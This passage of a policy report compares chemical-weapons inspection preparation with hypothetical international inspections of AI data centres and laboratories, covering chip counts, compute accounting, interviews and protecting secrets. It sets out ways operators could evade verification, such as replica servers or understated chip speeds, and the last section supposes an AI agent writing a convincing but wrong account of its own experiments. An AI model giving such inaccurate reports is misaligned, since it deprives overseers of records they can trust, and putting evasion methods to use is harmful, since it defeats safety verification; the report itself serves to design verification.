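Comparing different types of site would make preparation look harmful, probably because a Schedule 2 declaration contains far more that can be wrong than an OCPF declaration. Britain, Japan and Germany all give Schedule 2 sites more help, or stricter rules, than OCPFs. In 2018 inspectors found issues requiring further attention at nine of 42 Schedule 2 sites and only three of 169 OCPFs. Comparing prepared and unprepared plants of the same type would remove this problem but leave others. A large company with good accounting software may both prepare well and have a quick inspection because of its software, which would make preparation look more effective than it is. The effect would be understated if companies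 ask for help because they know their files are a mess.

Uncertainties would be the most important outcome to prevent, but they are too rare to show whether preparation works. The OPCW recorded none in 2012 or 2024. If one unprepared plant in 200 received an uncertainty and preparation halved the risk, a study would need more than 9,000 inspections of prepared plants and as many of unprepared ones to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At the present rate, that many inspections would take over 90 years.

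The case for preparation is stronger when it comes to protecting secrets. Thränert and Tucker (2007), in *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons*, concluded from numerous trial inspections that careful preparation, good organisation and managed access can protect business and military information. The trials support the claim that this is possible, but they do not establish how often an ordinary plant manages it.

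### A comparison that would settle it

No published study seems to compare similar plants with and without help. Some of the data for such a study already exist. The final report template that the OPCW (2016) issued for Schedule 1 sites has places for the start and end dates, issues requiring further attention, uncertainties and the host's cooperation, and national authorities know which plants they visited beforehand. But dates are too coarse for comparing how long inspections took, since one that ends at noon on the second day would look the same as one that ends at eight that evening.

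In the cleanest test, the national authority would draw lots when notice of an OCPF inspection arrives. Officials would visit half the plants, and the other half would get only the written guide and advice by telephone. Random assignment should leave few other differences between the two groups. The escorts would record how many hours the records check took, how long inspectors waited for documents and which questions remained unresolved at the end. Waiting until notice arrives also avoids visiting plants that inspectors will not see for decades.

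The number of inspections needed depends on how much time preparation saves. If the records check takes six hours on average, and typically varies by three hours either way, about 140 inspections in each group would give a four in five chance of detecting a saving of one hour. Both groups together would equal roughly two years of all the OCPF inspections in the world. Detecting a saving of two hours would take only about 35 inspections in each group. India, Japan and the United States together host some 60 industry inspections a year, so they could complete those 70 in a little over a year if most were at OCPFs. Japanese officials would have to stop visiting half their plants, which they may reasonably dislike, but uncertainties are so rare that the risk to those plants would be small.

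Early visits are harder to test, because inspectors reach only about 3 per cent of OCPFs in a year. Officials would do better to judge the visits by the number of errors in the next declaration, which they can check themselves.

Speed should not be the only measure in either study. An inspection may end early because the invoices were in order, or because well-trained staff gave the inspectors no leads to follow.

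### Could coaching help a violator?

Much of what these offices do to help honest companies avoid looking guilty would also be useful to someone with a forbidden programme. Officials list the questions that inspectors are likely to ask. The plant plans the tour route, and Swiss escorts look through doubtful documents before the inspectors see them. The escorts' duties listed by India's NACWC include guiding plant staff through the inspection and keeping the inspectors strictly within their mandate.

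Inspectors still choose which months and batches to check, but this gives only partial protection. If a company ran illegal batches in two months of the year and inspectors picked three months at random, they would hit at least one of the two about 45 per cent of the time, and would still have to recognise the false entries. Inspectors also do not choose which OCPF they visit. A lottery selects 3 per cent of OCPFs a year, so most violators are not inspected in a given year, and an owner who can expect to wait decades for an inspection gains little from coaching. Thränert and Tucker estimated in 2007 that about 500 of the declared OCPFs were high-risk, because they could switch quickly between products, and that inspectors reached only a small fraction of them each year.

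The need for records to reconcile is a better safeguard, at least at Schedule 2 sites. Practice in answering questions cannot make 160 tonnes of deliveries match 130 tonnes of use. To hide the gap, a company would have to falsify purchases, production logs, waste and sales so that they all agreed. It could also keep a diversion within the error of its scales. At a plant that handles 1,000 tonnes a year, an error of 1 per cent is ten tonnes, which is a great deal of weapons material. Probably only a comparison of several periods would reveal such a diversion. The safeguard is much weaker at an OCPF, where there is no full balance to reconcile.

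Evasive answers do draw attention, as the Japanese plant found when it refused to discuss an ordinary steel reactor. But this is a weak reply to this objection, because coaching teaches people not to be evasive. Once every honest plant has had the same training, a nervous or contradictory answer may be more informative than before, because fewer innocent people give one, but a violator who took the same course will sound as calm as everyone else.

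Physical evidence is harder to influence than testimony, because coaching an engineer does not remove a nerve-agent precursor from a sample. Thränert and Tucker note that inspectors at Schedule 2 sites use blinded software that reports only listed chemicals. This is enough to establish whether an undeclared listed chemical is present, but it would miss a new agent that is on no list. The larger weakness is that sampling is uncommon. The OPCW used it at six of its 200 industry inspections in 2024.

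Whether coaching does harm depends largely on who is breaking the treaty. If a company is deceiving its own government, an advance visit is in effect an extra inspection, by officials who speak the local language and may have legal powers. They could notice missing records before the international inspectors arrive. If the government itself is breaking the treaty, the same visit lets the escorts and the plant agree on a story, which the escorts can then enforce by sitting in on interviews. Even when only the company is cheating, the visit helps only if the national authority can act on what it finds. In 2007 fewer than half of the member states had the full set of laws the treaty calls for, according to Thränert and Tucker.

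Document filtering deserves more suspicion than a manual's advice about questions, because an escort who removes a file changes what evidence the inspectors can see. Hosts could reduce the danger by giving the inspectors a list of everything withheld, with the reasons, so that they could press for the items that mattered. Member states have moved the other way in at least one respect, by allowing inspected plants to copy the inspectors' notebooks to protect trade secrets. Thränert and Tucker warn that this could make inspectors less willing to report violations.

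The objection could also be tested, though nobody seems to have tried. Organisers of mock inspections could plant a false entry at every site, coach the staff at half of them, and see whether inspectors found fewer of the false entries at the coached sites.

### What people forget between inspections

At the 2024 rate, inspectors would visit an OCPF that qualifies for inspection about once every 32 years on average. For a Schedule 2 site, the interval is five or six years. From the start of the treaty to the end of 2018, inspectors made 2,144 visits to 1,895 different OCPFs. At most 249 of those sites could have had more than one visit, so at least 1,646 had exactly one.

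If a tenth of the people who hosted an inspection leave each year, a little over half will still be there when inspectors return to a Schedule 2 site, but only 3 per cent will be when they return to an OCPF after 32 years. The staff who meet inspectors at an OCPF have usually never had the skill of hosting an inspection, so "loss of skill" is almost the wrong description there.

Regular drills are hard to justify at most OCPFs. Five people who each spent one day a year rehearsing would use 160 working days before the average inspection. The inspection itself takes about 26, judging by what American companies report. At a Schedule 2 site, the same drill would use about 27 working days between inspections, which is easier to justify because the site gets less notice and has to produce more records.

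An OCPF should therefore keep only a few things permanently ready, such as its records, a list of contacts and a note on what happened at the last inspection, and train its staff once notice arrives. This favours Japan's practice of visiting nearly every plant after notice arrives over Britain's practice of visiting OCPFs that ask. It also requires enough notice to train the staff. In 2024 member states discussed lengthening the notice period, which would help an unpractised plant prepare but would also give a dishonest one more time to clean its reactors.

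Escorts can lose practice too. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's yearly figures list no British Schedule 2 inspections in 2019, 2020 or 2022. Worldwide, the pandemic cut industry inspections from 241 in 2019 to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, and they did not return to 200 until 2024. By then the rate of issues requiring further attention was about the same as in 2018, so any lasting loss of skill was too small to appear in that measure. Results from 2022, when many escorts were hosting their first inspection in two years, would be a better test.

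The OPCW has tried to address the problem among its own staff. In 2024 it gave 11 new inspectors 12 weeks of training, required refresher courses for the rest and rehired some former inspectors. It also held a field exercise with the United States to practise verification work that nobody had done for over ten years. The cheapest measure was five sessions that year to record what departing specialists knew. A plant could hold a similar session in the week after an inspection, while the people who hosted it still remember problems such as files they could not find.

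## Preparing a data centre for international inspectors

No agreement in force appears to provide for international inspections of data centres, so operators cannot learn from colleagues who have been through one. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government explained how that would work. As reported, neither step would let foreign inspectors into data centres.

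On 22 September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards for advanced AI and verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The American president rejected international regulation of AI in a speech at the United Nations the same week (AFP, 2026, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*). He and the heads of leading AI companies then agreed on voluntary domestic safety standards that include independent audits (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

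There also seems to be no public account of a trial inspection at a data centre. The nearest thing is a pilot by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, which the firm mentions in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is building a system to check declared work on one rack (a cabinet of servers) of Nvidia's H200 chips. The pilot tests equipment but doesn't give anyone practice in hosting inspectors. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) proposes voluntary pilots in working Australian data centres. It also cites the office that escorts OPCW inspectors in Australia as evidence that the country already has the bureaucratic experience.

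### What inspectors would check

Proposals differ in how far they rely on people or on devices. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. AI chips are the processors that train models and run them for users. A state would want to know that its rival's declared work was what the rival said it was, and that nobody was doing undeclared work at known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six "layers" of checks, each largely independent of the others:

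- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network cables between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

On-site inspection is not one of the six, but someone would still have to install the taps and sensors and conduct the interviews. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) proposes "digital perimeters" that would create a fixed record of a cluster's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway device that would capture this traffic for later checking.

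AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that an agreement does not have to wait for such devices. It proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's AI companies, where they could question staff and check hardware by hand. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a survey by David (in Somerville), a non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. A switched-off data centre should be much easier to inspect, since its electricity meter would show almost no power use.

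Two other proposals give inspectors a more limited role. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have them visit only the largest clusters and open randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for managed access if something looked wrong.

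The frequency of inspections would be a political choice. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three nuclear inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, and that no technical expert had worked out either number. Until negotiators choose a number for data centres, an operator cannot tell whether yearly drills would be worth holding.

The most detailed procedure comes from export control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out how the US Bureau of Industry and Security or private auditors could check that exported chips are still where they should be. The bureau enforces the rules on exporting AI chips and also leads the escort team at most American chemical plants. Such inspections enforce one country's law, but Avellar and Grunewald expect the same methods to be useful for international agreements.

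### Where the site ends and who owns the chips

Any rehearsal plan for an international visit has to be inferred from these proposals and from chemical practice. It could start with the site boundary, because that is harder to draw at a data centre than at a chemical plant. One company may own the building, power supply and cooling, while a tenant owns the servers in a locked cage and the tenant's customers use them from another continent.

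A declaration could cover either the building or the chips. If it covers the building, the operator has to answer for hardware that it doesn't own and may have no right to open. If each tenant declares its own chips, every declaration could be correct and still leave nobody responsible for shared areas such as the loading dock. German law avoids a similar gap at chemical plants by placing inspection duties on both the owner of the premises and the company that runs the plant. The same rule would probably suit data centres.

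The operator should mark on a map who controls each hall, cage and storeroom, and have the leases ready as proof. The declared site should include the loading dock, the spare-parts store and the repair room, since chips pass through all three. Contracts should require tenants to admit inspectors. Otherwise the operator may have to choose between breaking a contract and refusing an inspector's request.

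A contractual right to enter a tenant's cage doesn't ensure that anyone can open it at night. To test this, someone playing an inspector should ask to enter a cage when the tenant's office is closed, and time how long it takes to get in. American chemical companies have four hours to consent to an inspection, which gives a rough standard for comparison.

### Who must be in the room

The operator's site manager cannot answer questions on tenants' behalf, and many tenants' staff have never seen the electrical system. The table is inferred from the roles at chemical inspections.

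| Person | What only this person can settle |
|---|---|
| Operator's site manager | Access to shared areas, and decisions on the operator's behalf |
| Representative of each tenant covered by the agreement | Which information about the tenant's racks is confidential |
| Keeper of the hardware records | Where a chip is and how it got there |
| Power and cooling engineer | Which meters serve which racks, and where it is safe to walk |
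| Network engineer | Which cables leave the hall and who can use the chips remotely |
| Server technician | How to open, unplug and restart a machine |
| Head of the escort team | Whether a request falls within the agreement |
| Escorts' technical adviser | Whether an answer deals with the inspectors' question |

Each of them needs a deputy, and a deputy should attend at least one rehearsal. The state would also have to find escorts who understand the hardware.

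Escorts for chemical inspections check the inspectors' passports, and inspectors at a data centre may want to check their hosts' identities too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, of servers that had already left the country. It also included one defendant posing as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want companies to send in advance the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors.

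### The briefing, hardware records and power records

The opening briefing could closely follow the one given at chemical plants, but the operator would list the number and model of AI chips in each hall, with their owners, instead of presenting a table of products. Names are easy to get wrong. The building's engineers may call a hall "Hall B" while the tenant's inventory lists it under the name of a computing cluster, and an inspector who compares the two lists will think that a hall is missing. Japan's METI warns chemical plants about the same mistake with plant names.

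Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company supply several documents before the visit, including an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and shipping and receiving logs. American rules on exported chips do not generally require inventory logs, except from data centres that the bureau has approved in advance as "validated end users", which must also report twice a year. Other operators may find during a rehearsal that they know how many chips they bought but not where each one is.

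Power records offer a second check, much as electricity bills can show whether a chemical reactor was idle. Suppose each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, needs 1.3 kilowatts at full load. A declared stock of 19,000 chips would then need at most about 25 megawatts. If the building's meter shows 30, the extra 5 megawatts could run nearly 4,000 more chips. That power may be going to a tenant with no AI chips, but the operator can prove this only if the tenant has a separate meter. A low reading is much weaker evidence that there are no undeclared chips, because idle chips use little power.

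More detailed measurements might also show what the chips are doing. The Lowy Institute cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help tell training from other work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a set of measurements on H200 chips that includes training hidden in work declared as serving users, which gives researchers violations to look for. For now, an operator can at least find out how often its meters take readings and how long it keeps the data.

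### Planning the tour around secrets and uptime

A tour of a data centre could follow the path of a chip, as chemical inspectors follow a raw material through a plant. It would start at the loading dock and pass through the storeroom, the server hall and the repair room to the point where old hardware leaves the site. Staff should walk the route beforehand and check what visitors could learn from it, such as customers' names on cages, job names on screens or the cabling of a new cluster.

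Tenants differ in what they want to hide. One may want to hide the number of chips it owns, which is what the inspectors have come to count. The tenant can't solve this by covering its racks, so the agreement would have to settle who sees the number. The contents of a model are easier to protect during a count, because inspectors learn nothing about them from a serial number. Daley warns that each extra piece of assurance can expose something valuable, so the operator should ask every tenant to go through the expected requests one at a time.

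Photographs need a separate rule. Avellar and Grunewald want auditors to photograph the hardware, with the time and location recorded, and to take screenshots of the inventory. Chemical inspectors have to ask the host to take photographs for them. That arrangement would suit a shared hall better because the host's photographer can keep other tenants' racks out of the frame. A rehearsal should include taking a few photographs for the tenants' security staff to examine.

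Operators will worry most about interruptions, because a large training run ties thousands of chips together and unplugging one can stop the whole run until the software restarts it from a saved copy. A sensible rule, again taken from chemical inspections, is that the site's technicians handle the equipment at the inspectors' request and the inspectors never touch it. The technicians could begin with machines that are idle or due for maintenance, provided the inspectors can still choose others.

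Removing a few chips should be manageable, since data centres already replace faulty ones. Staff at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois replaced about 0.45 per cent of 1,056 chips a year, according to a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite. They suggest that officials could pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An operator could practise by choosing a serial number in the morning and checking whether staff have packed the chip and installed a spare by evening.

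Staff who monitor the data centre from elsewhere also need to know about the visit. AFP's *Data centre command hub keeps AI up and running* (2026) describes a command centre in Singapore where analysts for the operator Digital Realty watch maps and dashboards. Analysts who haven't been told about an inspection may mistake an open rack for a break-in or a fault. The inspectors also need a safety briefing, because data halls can be loud and hot, and some have fire systems that release gas.

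### A mock count with 60 chips missing

The chip count is the closest equivalent to a chemical mass balance, and an operator could practise it today. In this invented example, the records cover one year:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 18,400 |
| Received | + 2,600 |
| Retired | − 950 |
| Moved to other sites | − 1,050 |
| Expected stock | 19,000 |
| Found by staff | 18,940 |
| Missing | 60 |

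The missing 60 chips are about 0.3 per cent of the stock. Weighing errors might explain a gap of that size at a chemical plant, but chips are counted individually and each has a serial number. Staff should therefore compare the two lists of serial numbers before they look for explanations. A gap of 60 could also mean that 100 recorded chips are missing and 40 unrecorded ones are in the racks, which staff could not tell from the totals alone.

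In this case the comparison produces exactly 60 numbers. Forty belong to chips in five servers that a tenant sent to another site in the last week of the year, and nobody recorded the move. Twelve belong to faulty chips that the manufacturer has taken back for repair. The last eight belong to chips in a server behind a locked door that the people counting had walked past.

The staff now need to lower the expected stock by 40, to 18,960, and add the eight chips behind the door to their count, which makes 18,948 on site. With the 12 chips under repair, the total is 18,960, which matches the expected stock. The person playing the inspector should still ask for the other site's receipt with the 40 serial numbers on it and for the manufacturer's repair papers, and he should see the eight chips himself.

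He should also question entries that balance. At the replacement rate in the Illinois study, a stock of 18,400 chips would lose about 83 a year to faults, yet the site retired 950. The tenant may have replaced an old model, but a buyer could still be using the retired chips. A receipt from a recycling firm that lists only "mixed electronics, two pallets" would not rule that out.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests exercises in which people think through how an adversary would hide a data centre or a training run. An operator could do this on a small scale in a rehearsal by having one employee secretly alter a few entries before the count, to test whether anyone can find them.

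### What a random check of 100 racks can find

Inspectors would probably check a random sample of racks against the inventory, because they would not have time to repeat the whole count. At 30 seconds a chip, one group would need 158 hours to count 19,000 chips, well over the 96 hours allowed at a Schedule 2 chemical site.

Suppose that 2 per cent of the racks do not hold what the operator declared. Any one rack then has a 98 per cent chance of being correct. The chance that 100 racks chosen at random are all correct is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13 per cent. The inspectors would therefore find at least one misdeclared rack with a probability of about 87 per cent:

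1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

| Racks checked | Chance of finding one if 2% are wrong | Chance if 0.5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 22% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% |
| 150 | 95% | 53% |
| 200 | 98% | 63% |

The formula assumes a very large number of racks. At a site with 600 racks, 12 of them misdeclared, the chance is slightly higher, about 89 per cent, because the inspectors never check the same rack twice.

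It also assumes that an inspector who opens a misdeclared rack notices the problem. If inspectors notice only half the time, perhaps because replicas carry convincing labels, the chance falls from 87 to 63 per cent. Avellar and Grunewald recommend physically probing the equipment to see whether it works and checking the labels for tampering. A stronger but slower test is to have a powered-on chip prove its identity with a cryptographic key. Staff should rehearse this test too, because a genuine chip may fail it if the technician has never run it before.

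A sample can easily miss small gaps. If each rack holds 32 chips, the 60 missing ones would fill about two of the 600 racks. A check of 100 racks would include at least one of those two only about 31 per cent of the time. The sample makes large-scale cheating risky, but an honest operator still needs the full count to find its own mistakes.

The inspectors have to draw their random sample of racks after they arrive, and from the whole inventory. At ten minutes a rack, one group would need almost 17 hours to check 100 racks, so a site should expect two groups and provide technicians for both. A company can rehearse this cheaply by having a colleague at another site pick racks over a video link and direct someone with a camera to them. Avellar and Grunewald propose the same method for remote inspections.

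### Where the comparison with chemical plants fails

Chemical inspectors learn a lot by looking at a plant's equipment, but racks of AI chips look the same whether they are training a banned model, answering customers or forecasting the weather. Inspectors touring a data centre can therefore establish what hardware is present but learn almost nothing about how it is used.

The people on site cannot always explain it either. Unlike a chemical plant's engineers, who know what their reactors make, a data centre's technicians may keep a tenant's servers running for years without knowing what they compute. The customer may be in another country, and a finished model can be sent over the network without the delivery notes that a chemical would have. Staff will often have to answer honestly that they don't know, so the briefing should name someone who does, and the operator should have that person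 on call, even across several time zones. The records of training runs would mostly be at the AI laboratory.

The largest difference between preparing a chemical plant and a data centre is timing. A plant needs time to clean its reactors, while a data centre's user can switch jobs in minutes. Even with the 12 hours' notice of a challenge inspection, a user could stop forbidden work long before inspectors arrived. Notice is less of a problem when inspectors are counting chips, because moving thousands of servers takes time, though a dishonest operator could still move a few racks.

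Inspectors who need to know what the chips did last month would therefore have to rely on logs, or on taps and sensors that had been running the whole time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly argues that inspectors could visit data centres with present methods, but that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. If an agreement required continuously running taps and sensors, hosts would also have to rehearse, for example, what to do when a sensor fails and no inspector is there to see the repair.

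Even perfect monitoring would cover only the chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that violators could work in small secret data centres. According to AI Frontiers, one way to look for these is to compare the chips at declared sites with manufacturers' production and sales records. Careless counting would weaken that comparison. If 50 honest sites each left 60 chips unexplained, the total would be 3,000, enough to equip a secret project of the size that Baker and colleagues want an agreement to detect.

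## Preparing AI laboratories and the escorts who would accompany inspectors

To check a training run, inspectors would also have to visit the developer's offices, where most of the records are. No international inspectors appear to have done this yet. But in 2026 outside evaluators began working inside AI companies, and their experience suggests what a laboratory would have to prepare.

The best-documented visit was to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. From 12 August to 29 October, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. That is roughly 138 working days, more than seven times what inspectors spent on an average Schedule 2 inspection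 in 2024. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

### What a developer would have to show

Inspectors would need a declaration to check. Anthropic (2023) proposed something close to one in comments to the American government. Under the proposal, developers would confidentially register each large training run with their home government before starting it, and would report the model's type and specifications, the computing infrastructure, the expected completion date and their safety plans.

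The table is inferred from that proposal and from what evaluators have asked for. "Weights" are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| What inspectors want to confirm | Records to have ready | What those records could give away |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the training run | Job logs, chip-hours, dated saved copies of the model | Training methods and settings |
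| The amount of training data | Token counts for each dataset | Where the data came from and in what proportions |
| That the tested model is the trained one | A digital fingerprint of the weights | Almost nothing |
| The tests performed | Scores, dates, settings and failed tests | Test questions and dangerous abilities |
| That no other large run took place | A list of every job above an agreed size | Unannounced products and customers' work |

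The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the file of weights. Changing a single number in the file changes the code, and nobody can recover the weights from the code. Staff could calculate it in front of the inspectors when training ends and again when testing starts. Matching codes would prove that the file is the same, but not that it came from the declared run.

A list of test scores is weak evidence unless each score can be linked to the version of the model that produced it. For a review of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. A laboratory preparing for inspectors should store the model's fingerprint and the test settings with every score, because the people who ran the test may not remember which version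 they used.

Inspectors and a laboratory may disagree even when the laboratory's files are complete. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen the private version of the risk report and a good deal of other internal data, so missing evidence was probably not the main reason for the disagreement. Inspectors should be able to record such a dispute without implying that the laboratory hid something.

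### What it would have to protect

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites computing power and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. Inspectors checking a limit on training runs would need to see both. A chemical company can usually prove how much it made without revealing its recipe, but an AI developer's job logs show both how much computing power a run used and much of how the model was trained.

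Amodo suggests agreeing on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, while the company withholds weights, training data, customer data and the contents of its tests. Customer data should be the easiest to withhold, since inspectors can check the size of a training run without reading anyone's conversations. Training methods are harder to protect. A laboratory could prepare a second version of each job log that shows the start and end times, number of chips and fingerprint of the result but leaves out the settings. Inspectors would choose a few entries and compare them with the originals on a company computer, without taking copies.

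Anthropic's dealings with METR show that disputes over secrets can arise even between willing partners. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control, as Ough reported in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (2026). Two months later, METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. Halfway through the visit, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities work, according to Bot Mutiny. A company can drop a check by evaluators it has invited, but international inspectors would probably record that as a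 refusal.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends letting auditors read unredacted safety information and confirm that the redactions in the public version are reasonable. This helps the public, who can trust an auditor they consider independent, but it helps less in a treaty between rival states. There, the inspectors' government may favour the competitors that the company wants to keep from learning its methods.

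AI Frontiers answers that rival states can already steal most of these secrets through hacking, bribery and staff turnover. It proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Inspectors with that much access could notice violations that a three-day visit would miss. Unlike thieves, though, they would be entitled to read this material every day, without having to find what is valuable or risk getting caught. A company would therefore have little reason to volunteer for a trial on those terms.

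Evaluators can also leak secrets by accident. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that someone who reviews several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Erasing inspectors' laptops before they leave does not prevent this, because they still remember what they learned. Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An inspectorate that kept several laboratories' training records in one place would attract more determined attackers.

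### A training run with 13 per cent missing

A laboratory can rehearse the records check on any large run it has finished. Suppose it used 16,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip performed 4×10¹⁴ operations a second while the run was making progress. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the chips could have performed:

16,000 × 30 × 86,400 × 4×10¹⁴ ≈ 1.66×10²⁵ operations

The second estimate is based on the finished model, which has 200 billion parameters (also called weights) and was trained on 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights.

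6 × 200 billion × 12 trillion = 1.44×10²⁵ operations

The difference is 2.2×10²⁴ operations, or 13 per cent of what the chips could have done. That would be enough to train another model with 70 billion parameters on about 5 trillion tokens, so inspectors could not treat it as negligible.

Staff will find it easier to look for the gap in chip-days, because job logs record chips and hours. One chip-day is one chip in use or reserved for a day. In this invented example, the logs lead to the following account:

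| | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Reserved for the run (16,000 × 30) | 480,000 |
| Needed for the declared model | − 416,700 |
| Gap to explain | 63,300 |
| 45 interruptions, costing an hour each on all chips | − 30,000 |
| A failed first attempt that ran for a day and a half | − 24,000 |
| Tests on saved copies of the model | − 3,300 |
| Still unexplained | 6,000 |

The person playing the inspector should not accept "restarts" as an explanation for all 45 interruptions. He could choose five and ask for their fault reports. If half of each lost hour was spent waiting for the software to restart, the data centre's power meter should show a dip at that time. The other half, spent repeating work done since the last saved copy, would use normal power. He should also ask for the failed attempt's saved copies and the graph that showed staff the model had stopped improving.

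A research team used the last 6,000 chip-days when it borrowed 1,000 chips for six days. The team trained a model with 7 billion parameters to compare two mixtures of data, and logged the work under the main run's project name. Whether the laboratory should have declared this work depends on the size limit in the agreement, but either way it's better for a colleague to find it than for a foreign inspector to.

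The neat total is also suspect. If the chips' true average speed was 3.9×10¹⁴ operations a second, the first estimate falls by 2.5 per cent, which is twice the compute the small model used. If the two estimates were the only evidence, someone could therefore hide such a model by slightly lowering the declared speed. Baker and colleagues list estimating a cluster's best achievable speed and expected power draw among the unsolved research problems. Until someone solves these problems, job logs will be better evidence than the totals.

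Staff also need to know when the formula doesn't apply. Some models use only part of their weights for each token. If this one used 40 billion of its 200 billion parameters at a time, the second estimate would be a fifth as large and the gap would grow to 83 per cent. An engineer who quoted the wrong parameter count could make an ordinary run look like a violation or hide a real one. The formula also leaves out most of the work done after the main training phase, when the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, so that work needs its own log.

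### Interview practice for researchers

Inspectors would probably rely more on interviews at an AI laboratory than at a chemical plant, where they can look at the equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective, and as useful for checking claims about models, development practices and chip production. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because interviews are less useful if the people who took part in a violation can lie well.

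METR already trains its staff to handle difficult questions, though its purpose is to protect the companies it works with. Each new employee has one-to-one training that includes live mock questioning, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). METR also warns staff about easy mistakes, such as putting sensitive details in a meeting name that appears on a room's booking display, or confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, since a listener can work out the answer by elimination.

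A researcher could reveal confidential information by refusing to answer only some of an inspector's questions. Suppose an inspector asks whether her team used any of five training methods. If she answers "no" to four and "I can't discuss that" to the fifth, she reveals that the team used the fifth method. If all five questions are outside the inspection's mandate, she should give the same reply to each and let the escort explain why.

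Staff also need to practise answering questions about figures. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. One researcher could honestly tell an inspector "less than two" and another "about two". A manager could ask several people separately for the same figure, then ask each what it measures and where it comes from. If the answers differ, the laboratory should write down a definition of the figure rather than an approved answer.

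As at chemical plants, coaching could also help staff hide a violation. One safeguard is to rehearse with an invented project and never discuss the run that inspectors are coming to check. Staff would still learn to answer briefly, admit what they don't know and recognise questions they should refer to an escort.

Few researchers would report a violation with a government escort and perhaps their manager listening. An agreement on AI would need to give employees a private way to contact the inspectors, and training should teach every employee how to use it.

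### When AI agents wrote the code

At a laboratory, the person responsible for a piece of work may not have done it, because AI agents write code, start experiments and read the results, sometimes for many hours without help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks lasting at least 16 hours. If an agent started 200 small experiments overnight, no researcher will remember why the 140th used twice as many chips as the others.

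The laboratory therefore needs to save the explanation for each job when the work happens. The log should contain the instruction the agent received, the name of the person who authorised the job, the code version and the chips used. To rehearse, someone picks a job at random and gives the person who authorised it an hour to explain it from these records. The agent should not write the explanation during that hour, because it may produce a convincing account that is wrong, and inspectors would have no way to tell.

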